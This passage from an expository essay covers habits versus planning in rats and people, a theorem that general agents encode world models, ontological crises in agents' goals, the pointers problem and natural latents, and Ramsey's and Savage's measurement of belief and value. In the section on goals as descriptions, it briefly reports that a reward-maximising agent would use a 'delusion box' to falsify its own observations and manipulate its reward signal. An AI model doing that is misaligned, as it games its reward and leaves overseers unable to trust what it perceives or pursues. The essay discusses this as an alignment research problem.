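Adams (1982) then found that the illness treatment did not reduce pressing in rats that had more training. Psychologists call behaviour *goal-directed* if it changes when the outcome loses its value, and a *habit* if it persists (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). On the usual account, control gradually shifts from one brain system to another as the behaviour is repeated, and studies of rats with brain lesions support the idea of two systems.

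Habit formation depends on more than the amount of training. Rats form habits more readily when rewards become available after intervals of time than when rewards depend on the number of presses. With timed rewards, pressing faster brings little extra food. Rats that choose between two responses during training can also remain goal-directed after long practice.

A rat that keeps pressing the lever in a devaluation test may have stored a *value* for pressing. Or reward may have strengthened a direct link between the sight of the lever and the movement, without the rat ranking pressing above anything else. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the rat will keep pressing.

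### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to detect both methods in people. Seventeen adults each made 201 pairs of choices. The first choice was between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two coloured screens 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent of the time. Each screen offered two options, which might pay money. The chances of payment changed gradually throughout the experiment, while the 70 and 30 per cent chances stayed fixed.

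Trials with an unusual transition help distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose the left symbol usually leads to the pink screen and the right symbol to the blue one, each with probability 0.7. Someone chooses left, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left led to a reward. A planner raises its estimate for blue and becomes more likely to choose right, because right usually leads there. If the estimate for blue rises by 0.1, the value of right rises by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the value of left by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

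People's choices showed both patterns. They repeated their first choice more often after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the two kinds of value to each person's choices. The median weight was 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. The weights varied a good deal between people, and choices did not shift significantly towards habit during the session.

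The 61 per cent may reflect the design of the task as much as the way people choose. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original version of the task gave participants little incentive to plan, so those who relied on stored values lost little.

Daw and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with prediction errors, reflected both model-free values and values computed by planning, although they had expected it to follow model-free values alone. It reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices also relied more on planning. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that planning helps train the stored values. A person would work out what to do, store the answer, and later act on it without planning again. A stored value then need not come from past rewards, but it would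 still go out of date when the person's beliefs or goals changed.

### Trying to produce habits in people

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits in people as it does in rats, longer training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. Only one experiment, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009), had shown this when de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to show it. The last two attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

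| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
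| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

After training, the experimenters removed the value of one outcome, for instance by disconnecting one of two shock electrodes or letting people eat as much of one snack as they wanted. In all five experiments, people reduced their responses for the devalued outcome more than their responses for the other. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the electrode that was still connected. Longer training did not reliably weaken this effect in any experiment.

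De Wit and colleagues warn against concluding that repetition does not create habits in people. Participants kept responding for devalued outcomes to some extent, especially for the snacks, and three days may be too short to form a habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average. In addition, Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy and probably stressful brain scanner, which may have made planning harder.

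Another weakness of devaluation tests is that someone may fail one because of either a strong habit or poor planning. De Wit and colleagues report that, in two studies, people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, while the strength of their model-free learning did not predict how well they adjusted. So although the task seemed to offer a way to measure habit and planning separately, the 61 per cent doesn't seem to measure the tendency to keep pressing for something one no longer wants.

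Later experiments have had more success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on a mobile app and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, the opposite of what the usual account predicts. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another, and have not yet tested whether the task predicts everyday habits.

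The evidence that people and rats can plan is therefore stronger than the evidence that their habits consist of stored values. An agent could still, in principle, choose from stored values alone, but it would adapt slowly, and its values would be useful only for the goal that determined its past payoffs.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot succeed at enough different goals unless its behaviour encodes how the world works. Some researchers have hoped that agents could handle many goals without a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could react to what it senses instead of representing the world internally.

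The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Someone gives the agent a goal, and its policy determines its next action from that goal and what has happened so far. A goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, to complete a sequence of such steps, or to complete any one of several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.

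The theorem also assumes the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.2 would succeed at least 40 per cent of the time at a goal the best policy achieves half the time. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality or that it learned in any particular way.

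They recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. We tell a perfectly competent agent to step left or right and then pull the lever ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 2, stepping left has a 38 per cent chance of success, so the agent steps right. When k is 3, stepping left has a 65 per cent chance, so it steps left. The switch between 2 and 3 suggests that the door opens about three times in ten.

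More pulls give a finer estimate. If P is the true probability of some transition, the theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is no larger than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a perfectly competent agent and a transition with probability 0.5, this bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if it can handle deep enough goals. But it can remain ignorant of rare events. At depth 51, the bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is about 0.02, so the estimate could be zero.

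Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences without showing that those probabilities are accurate. But Richens and colleagues can recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

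### Agents the theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, such as the one that chose between A and B, and it gives no useful information about an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can't infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its policy. The observer can learn at most which action is more likely to produce a result, and that action could still have almost any chance of success.

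Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent consults a model. An agent might have a separate table of stored action values for every goal. If it were competent enough, we could recover the door's probability from its choices, even though that probability isn't stored in any of its tables. But if someone repaired the lever, the agent would have to revise the entries for every goal that involves the door. It would contain a model of the world in Richens and colleagues' sense but couldn't change one belief at a time.

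Such tables would soon become impossibly large, as Pollock argued about preference rankings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent with many goals therefore probably calculates at least some of its choices, but this follows from limits on storage, not from the theorem.

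The theorem also can't show that a capable agent must keep its goals separate from its beliefs, because it assumes that we can give the agent a new goal without changing anything else about it.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, if δ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and an observer could learn nothing from its choices. He also shows that agents need only succeed at simpler goals, each with two alternatives.

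He also extends the theorem to agents that cannot fully see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. To choose the better first move, it must still act as though it knew the door's probability. The theorem no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that always observes the same thing can then do as well as possible without knowing anything about the underlying states.

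## What happens to a goal when the description of the world changes?

In Cifuentes's theorem, someone else sets the agent's goals, and those goals refer to the real states of the environment. An agent with goals of its own can state them only in the terms it uses to describe the world, and those terms may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a collector believes that matter consists of basic substances such as water, gold and diamond. Her utility function assigns 1 to worlds where her box contains diamond and 0 to worlds where it does not. She then studies chemistry and comes to believe that everything is made of atoms. None of the worlds she now thinks possible contains a basic substance called diamond, so her utility function does not apply to any of them.

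She will probably conclude that diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, and keep collecting it. But she can now describe things her old utility function never covered, such as a fragment of ten carbon atoms or a crystal with silicon atoms scattered through it, and she has to decide whether she wants those too.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal may no longer be well defined. How bad the crisis is depends on what the new ontology leaves out. For example, physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. *Ontological Crisis* gives the usual human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of her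 goals no longer make sense.

Ordinary learning only moves probability between possibilities the agent already had in mind. For new possibilities, economists have proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) traces to Karni and Vierø (2013). The rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Someone who thinks rain is twice as likely as snow, and then learns that hail exists, should still think rain is twice as likely as snow. The rule can fail when the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. It also covers only beliefs, but the collector needs a rule for her values.

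### Averaging the old utilities

De Blanc proposes to match each state in the new ontology to states in the old one, with weights that add up to 1, and then average the old utilities:

U(new state) = w₁ × U(old state 1) + w₂ × U(old state 2) + …

Suppose "diamond in the box" is worth 1 and "glass in the box" is worth 0. If the crystal with scattered silicon matches the first description with weight 0.8 and the second with weight 0.2, then having that crystal in the box is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

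De Blanc finds the weights by comparing the predictions of the two models. Each model has finitely many hidden states. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. To test a set of weights, we translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. The closer this result is to the new model's prediction, the better the weights. De Blanc runs the test in both directions, includes predictions about observations, and has a computer search for the weights with the smallest total error.

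He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end is therefore still worth 1 and every other square 0, as hoped. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same weights would make the fourth of the five squares worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

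De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same inputs and outputs, and becomes impractical for large ones. The search can also settle on weights that no small change would improve, even when much better ones exist.

Another weakness is that the weights depend only on predictions. Suppose the collector used to distinguish true diamonds from perfect copies made by spirits. She made the same predictions about both but valued only the true ones. Matching carbon crystals to true diamonds then fits as well as matching them to copies, but the first match makes the crystals worth 1 and the second makes them worth 0.

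The averaging is also open to question. A utility of 0.8 means the collector would be indifferent between the crystal with silicon in it and an 80 per cent chance of a pure diamond. But the crystal isn't a gamble, since she knows exactly what it is. A purist might value it at 0 and someone who only likes the sparkle might value it at 1, but the formula gives 0.8 in both cases.

### Goals as descriptions to be matched

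An agent could avoid the crisis if its utility depended only on its observations, because its inputs stay the same whatever theory it adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises a reward signal in this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and because the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

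Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated the danger with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that maximises observed reward will use the box if it is confident enough that the box works, because the box would let it give itself the maximum reward at every step.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent should first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the model. If h is everything the agent has done and observed, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the hidden histories that could lie behind it, then

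u(h) = P(z₁ | h) × u(h, z₁) + P(z₂ | h) × u(h, z₂) + …

Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

He tests the idea on an agent in an environment with three true-or-false variables, two of which it can observe. The agent gets 1 unit of utility whenever its action matches the third. The third always equals what one of the others was a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. The agent could feed itself false observations, but it would then lose track of the sequence, which breaks at random about once in a hundred steps. Its chance of a match would fall towards one half, so it doesn't falsify its observations. This protection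 disappears in an environment without randomness, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it.

Nobody can write the utility function in terms of the model's variables before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard therefore states the goal as a description, which the agent matches to something in whatever model it learns. In the test, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". For an agent in the physical world, it might include a person's name, address and photographs. The agent can match the description again whenever its model changes, so the goal can survive a change of ontology.

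But a description may match nothing in the new model, or it may match several things. In that case, Hibbard writes, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in the hope of finding a match. The collector could describe what she wants as "the clear stone that scratches glass". That description still applies after the discovery of atoms, but it also fits moissanite, a compound of silicon and carbon. To choose a better description, she would have to know what she cared about in diamonds.

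### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against defining utility on whole worlds. He rejects a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a world is a physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle. On this view, a rational agent's preferences are a utility function that assigns a number to each world, and a computer program could calculate that number.

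Demski's first argument is about ontology. If the universe consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, reductive utility requires her utility function to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The collector's utility function would likewise need to detect diamonds in an arrangement of quarks, although people wanted diamonds long before anyone knew of quarks.

Demski prefers to start from what an agent can think about, as Jeffrey's framework does. Propositions about tables then have the same standing as propositions about quarks, since the agent infers both from experience. Complete worlds need not exist, because it may always be possible to add detail. The values of propositions must still fit together as Jeffrey's equation requires, but the agent doesn't have to calculate them from the utilities of worlds. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately,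 and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

His second argument is about computability. A program that calculates a utility must give an answer, to whatever precision we ask for, after reading a finite number of facts about the world. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for pushing a button, on any day, and −10 if it never pushes it. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program can read the digits in order and answer "10" when it reaches a 1. But if the agent never pushes the button, the program will keep reading forever, because it can never rule out a 1 further along. So no program can calculate this simple utility function.

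The agent may still be able to calculate its expected utility. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will never push the button, a 1/4 chance that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a push, the chance that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a push, the chance is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6. The agent never needs to evaluate an endless string. It would in fact push the button immediately, because that guarantees a utility of 10.

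The problem is harder if waiting brings some benefit. An agent might then put off pushing the button forever, while believing each day that it would eventually do so. Demski accepts that this could happen under the approach he favours. That approach builds on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It lets an agent revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets.

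Demski later acknowledged that he had combined separate claims into one view to make the contrast clearer. Someone could reject complete worlds and still think utility must be computable, or accept complete worlds and deny that utility must be computable. He also credited most of the ideas to Jeffrey.

### Kosoy's replies

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem. But in a review of Demski's essay, she argues that Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language the propositions are in and how the agent should revise the values it assigns to them as it observes the world.

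Suppose the collector values "there is a diamond in my box" at 10, and then learns that laboratories can make diamonds. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that any diamond she gets will come from a laboratory. She could value both kinds at 10, or she could value mined diamonds at 13 and laboratory ones at 3, which still average 10 (0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10). Jeffrey's equation allows either, and it doesn't even require her to keep the original 10.

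Kosoy also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, by defining them in a coarse vocabulary instead of that of fundamental physics. The collector's utilities would still refer to stones and boxes after she learned about atoms. Learning about atoms would only give her a more detailed account of how stones behave, which would help her predict what will bring her a diamond. On this view, someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, possibly with fuzzy boundaries. Kosoy has developed a theory of this kind, called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which uses a more general notion of expectation than the ordinary probabilistic one. She accepts that it has drawbacks.

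Demski answered that people don't have one clear coarse vocabulary. Someone might value beautiful things even if nobody ever sees them, and it is hard to say what objects that value is about. People also switch between ways of describing society, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and reconciling the values in them takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy thinks the example of unseen beauty is ill-defined. She would treat human preferences as changing over time, and would not expect a theory of rationality to determine how they change.

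Kosoy's proposal seems to work well for the collector, because stones still exist in a world of atoms. It is less helpful to the believer who loses her faith, because her coarse vocabulary itself no longer fits the world.

Kosoy also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can calculate, some of which leave an agent with no best policy. For example, if the button pays slightly more for each day the agent waits, pushing it tomorrow is always better than pushing it today, but never pushing it is worst. Demski would accept a limit on how much the agent loses instead of a best policy. He wants the theory to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it does not rule out ones that people have.

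In other cases, no program can calculate the expectation either. Kosoy imagines that chance selects a computer program at the beginning of time, and that the button goes down on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can calculate the chance that the button goes down on any given day. But the chance that it ever goes down is the chance that a random program stops. Mathematicians call this number Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate it. Replacing utilities with expectations therefore helps only when the expectations are easier to calculate, and Kosoy questions how often they are.

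### The pointers problem

Hibbard, Demski and Kosoy allow values to be about things an agent infers rather than observes. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what those things correspond to outside the agent's head. He calls them *latent variables*, the statistical term for quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent variables because our eyes and ears receive only light and sound.

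Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, so his values do not depend only on what he observes. He wants those people to *be* happy, and believing that they are would not be enough. But he doesn't directly care about molecules. His values therefore seem to depend on how the world really is, but described in terms that come from his own model and may refer to nothing. Someone could want ghosts to really be happy, even though there are no ghosts. Pollock's test of what a fully informed agent would like doesn't help here, because such an agent would know that there are no ghosts.

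The problem becomes practical when one agent tries to help another. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures show mass graves on the news. Other worlds contain a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she ranks them as highly as worlds without one. The system may conclude that she objects only to genocides that get reported. She wanted it to learn how good each world is by her standards, but it has learned how good she *thinks* each world is.

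The system could use her model of the world, but then it would repeat her mistakes. If it uses a better model of its own, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth thinks some of them will, because concepts like "tree" correspond to a real pattern. Anyone who has studied one tree can predict a lot about the next, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern.

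### When does a concept survive translation?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is certain to exist. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. The paper asks when the first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses. Each agent's variable must satisfy a condition called *mediation*, which means that it explains everything the different parts of the data have in common, so that once we know the variable, one part tells us nothing more about the others.

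They show that the first agent has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning we can work it out from any one part of the data. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which we can work out from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once we know the temperature, the details of one portion don't help us predict those of a distant one. De Blanc worries about an agent that aims to maintain a certain temperature and then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. If the theorem applies, the agent can still find the temperature in its new model.

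To see why redundancy is enough, suppose we can read the temperature off either of two portions of the gas. The two portions then have the temperature in common, so any variable that explains everything they have in common must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because the second agent might use the complete state of either portion as his variable. The first agent's variable can be a function of the second's in both cases only if each portion alone determines it.

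The bias of a coin does not satisfy redundancy exactly, because neither of two batches of 1,000 tosses would reveal it precisely. Which side came up more often is usually the same in both batches, so that variable comes close to satisfying redundancy. The theorems allow for small errors of this kind, but many sets of data have no variable that satisfies both conditions even approximately.

The collector's concept of diamond probably does well on this test. We can identify the material from any chip of a stone, and once we know the material, we learn little more about one chip by examining another. "Diamond that once belonged to a queen" does badly, because we can't learn who owned the stone from a chip. The theorem also requires the old and new models to agree about the observations, so after a scientific discovery it applies only to observations that both theories predict equally well. And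 it guarantees only that the collector can find diamonds in her new ontology, not that she should still want them.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) has a similar aim. Its central claim, as *Elementary Condensation* summarises it, is roughly that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, the theory starts, as natural latents do, from agreement on a few variables, such as scientific instrument readings, and tries to derive agreement on more abstract ones.

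Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how values carry over when one set of features replaces another. They calculate the value of a course of events by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much the person likes it, then adding the results. The new features can represent the person's values if each of her original features is a weighted sum of the new ones, in a way that also fits her beliefs about what she observes. If "sparkle" is worth 10 to the collector and equals twice new feature A plus new feature B, then A is worth 20 and B is worth 10.

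Her concept of diamond is harder to translate. Suppose the new features are "carbon" and "has the diamond structure", each either 0 or 1. Graphite has only the first feature, and a silicon crystal has only the second. No weighted sum of the two gives 1 to diamond and 0 to both graphite and silicon. If each feature counts for one half, graphite and silicon are each worth half as much as diamond. The new set would need a separate feature for the combination, like the exceptions that Pollock's agent stores. Lang and Forré suggest taking features from the internal representations of large AI models, which might already include such combinations, but they have not tested this.

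## Can beliefs and values be worked out from choices?

To carry a person's values over to a better description of the world, we first have to know what those values are. Economists and philosophers have long hoped to work them out from people's choices. This is difficult because a choice depends on both beliefs and values. A neighbour who sees the traveller board the bus can infer that she doesn't think a jam very likely only if he already knows how much she minds being late.

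To measure her beliefs with bets, we need to know how much she values the prizes, and to measure her values with lotteries, we need to know how likely she thinks each prize is. Frank Ramsey found a way out of this apparent circle in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey first looks for a proposition that the agent thinks exactly as likely to be true as false. It must also be *ethically neutral*, meaning that she doesn't care whether it is true, whatever else is the case. "This coin will land heads" is probably ethically neutral, but "My team will win on Saturday" is not for a football fan, because she would enjoy any prize more if her team had also won.

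Suppose an experimenter offers the hiker two gambles. One takes her to the golden city if the coin lands heads and to the badlands if it lands tails. The other does the reverse. If b is her credence in heads, she is indifferent between them when

b × u(city) + (1 − b) × u(badlands) = b × u(badlands) + (1 − b) × u(city).

Since she prefers the city to the badlands, this is true only if b is 1/2. Her indifference shows that she treats the coin as fair, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume that it is fair.

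We can now use the coin to measure her values. We set the city at 1 and the badlands at −1, then look for an outcome she likes exactly as much as a coin flip between them. Suppose it is camping at the fork, which must then be halfway between them, at 0. If she also likes the village exactly as much as a coin flip between the city and camping, the village is at 0.5. If she likes the swamp exactly as much as a coin flip between camping and the badlands, the swamp is at −0.5. MacBride, Marion and colleagues derive the general rule in *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (2023). If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", the gap in utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D.

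With a utility scale, the experimenter can measure her credence in anything else, such as rain tonight. Suppose she is indifferent between the village for certain and a gamble that leads to the city if it rains and to the badlands if it doesn't. If c is her credence in rain, then

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 0.5,

so c is 0.75. If she had been indifferent between the gamble and the swamp, c would have been 0.25. Should she care about the rain itself, the experimenter has to include it in the descriptions of the prizes.

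All these calculations assume that she maximises expected utility. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had discarded this theory of action, but he thought it close enough to the truth to be useful. He wrote that measurement "cannot be accomplished without introducing a certain amount of hypothesis or fiction".

The assumption matters for the cautious hiker, who squares the probability of doing better. She values the swamp at −0.5 and the coin flip between the city and the badlands at −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so she finds them equally good. The experimenter would then wrongly put the swamp at 0. If he kept asking, he would eventually discover that no single scale fits all her answers.

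The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* reports two common objections to the method. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who convinces a subject that the experimenter has "the power of the Almighty" and can bring about whichever world she picks. The first objection is that believing this would change many of the beliefs the experimenter wants to measure. The second is that Ramsey gives no reason to think that even one proposition is ethically neutral for anyone. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a new theorem that doesn't require ethically neutral propositions.

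### Savage's theorem as a measurement

Ramsey measured values first and used them to find credences. Leonard Savage found credences first, using bets. He defined an agent as considering one event more probable than another if she would rather have a prize depend on the first.

This definition makes sense only if her preferences are orderly enough. Savage's six axioms ensure that they are.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
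|---|---|---|
| P1, Ordering | Her ranking of acts is complete and transitive. | There is a single ranking for the numbers to represent. |
| P2, Sure Thing Principle | States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to how she ranks them. | We can study her preferences about one event without knowing what she would get otherwise. |
| P3, State Neutrality | She ranks outcomes the same way whichever state is actual. | A preference for one bet over another cannot come from a prize that is better in one state than in another. |
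| P4 | Changing the prize does not change which event she would rather bet on. | Her bets rank events by probability in the same way whatever the stakes. |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all acts. | There is something she would rather win than not. |
| P6, Non-atomicity | If she prefers one act to another, we can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one piece does not reverse her preference. | There are events as improbable as we like, so we can turn the ranking of events into exact numbers. |

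Coin tosses can turn a ranking into a number. Suppose the hiker considers the eight possible sequences of three tosses equally probable. If she would rather bet on Left World than on any five of these sequences, but would rather bet on any six than on Left World, her probability for Left World is between 0.625 and 0.75. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, which narrows the range to about a tenth of a percentage point.

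Once Savage has a person's probabilities, he can treat every act as a lottery with known odds and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to find her utilities. He proved that if she satisfies his axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which she ranks acts by expected utility.

### Is a credence anything more than a pattern in choices?

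Suppose an experimenter has concluded that the hiker's credence in rain is 0.75. A realist would say the experiment measured, perhaps inaccurately, something in her mind that helps explain her choices. A constructivist would say that having a credence of 0.75 is just having preferences that fit that number. Constructivists thus treat probabilities the way formalists treat utilities.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes constructivism as the standard interpretation of Savage's and Jeffrey's results. Ramsey had some sympathy with it, and suggested that when we say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, we may mean only that the chicken avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to his essay, he replaced his psychological reading of probability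 with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

Constructivism appeals to economists who distrust talk of beliefs and desires that goes beyond what behaviour can reveal. But it has trouble with someone who doesn't care about anything, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Eriksson and Hájek (2007). She could see black clouds and think rain more likely than sunshine, yet be indifferent between bets on the two because she wouldn't want the prize. Under Savage's definition, she considers all events equally probable, including "it will either rain or not" and "it will both rain and not". Savage's theorem doesn't apply to her, because she violates axiom P5, and perhaps nobody is like her. But if belief were only a pattern in preferences, she couldn't have opinions about the weather, and it seems obvious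 that she could.

Constructivism also makes it hard to criticise anyone for choosing badly. On this view, a person has particular probabilities and utilities only if her choices maximise expected utility according to them, so there is no point in telling her that she ought to maximise it.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, add that ordinary people don't satisfy the axioms. Some drivers go three miles out of their way to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, and spend more on the extra driving than they save. We could say that these drivers are maximising expected utility because they love a bargain. But if we count every habit and impulse as part of utility, then utility becomes whatever is left of a preference after we take out belief, and it no longer measures what the driver wants.

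Meacham and Weisberg consider several weaker claims that a defender of constructivism could make. One is that people roughly satisfy the axioms, so the theorem roughly describes their beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict choices better. Another is that the theorem *would* describe our minds if we satisfied the axioms. They answer that we have no evidence about such people, who might make their decisions in many different ways. Finally, a defender could define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem provides. Most of us would then have no degrees of belief, and it is unclear why we should be interested in degrees of belief defined this way.

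These arguments count most strongly against constructivism as an account of what beliefs and desires are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johanna Thoma (2021) and Kate Vredenburgh (2020) have defended revealed preference theory at least in empirical economics. This more limited defence seems easier to sustain, because an economist forecasting petrol sales at a new price needs a compact description of what drivers do, which can be accurate even if it does not describe what goes on in their minds.

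### Different beliefs with a different rule

A realist can accept all these objections, because she never claimed that beliefs are patterns in preferences. Her problem is that Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, shows only that we *can* represent an agent as maximising expected utility, not that the agent actually does so. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could also represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller.

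They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that his beliefs and desires then change to those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences between acts stay the same. The theorem gives the same probabilities and utilities as before, which are now wrong. Holmes would have a strange mind, since he would keep choosing acts that no longer serve his ends as he sees them, but the theorem doesn't rule this out.

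Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the agent doesn't have to be as strange as Holmes. Preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided that the agent combines them with her values by a different rule. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which each probability p becomes

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

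A probability of 0.2 becomes −0.75, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 3, and certainty becomes infinity. The new numbers can be negative and have no upper limit, so they are not probabilities. After talking to the shepherd, the hiker would believe in Left World to degree −0.75 and in Right World to degree 3. Suppose she weights each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), where f is her degree of belief. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so left scores −0.2 and right scores 0.2, as before. She will make the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser at every fork.

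The philosopher David Christensen had hoped to connect beliefs to preferences with the norm that you ought to prefer to stake a prize on whichever of two events you think is more likely. But this norm doesn't rule out the new numbers, because they put events in the same order as the probabilities do.

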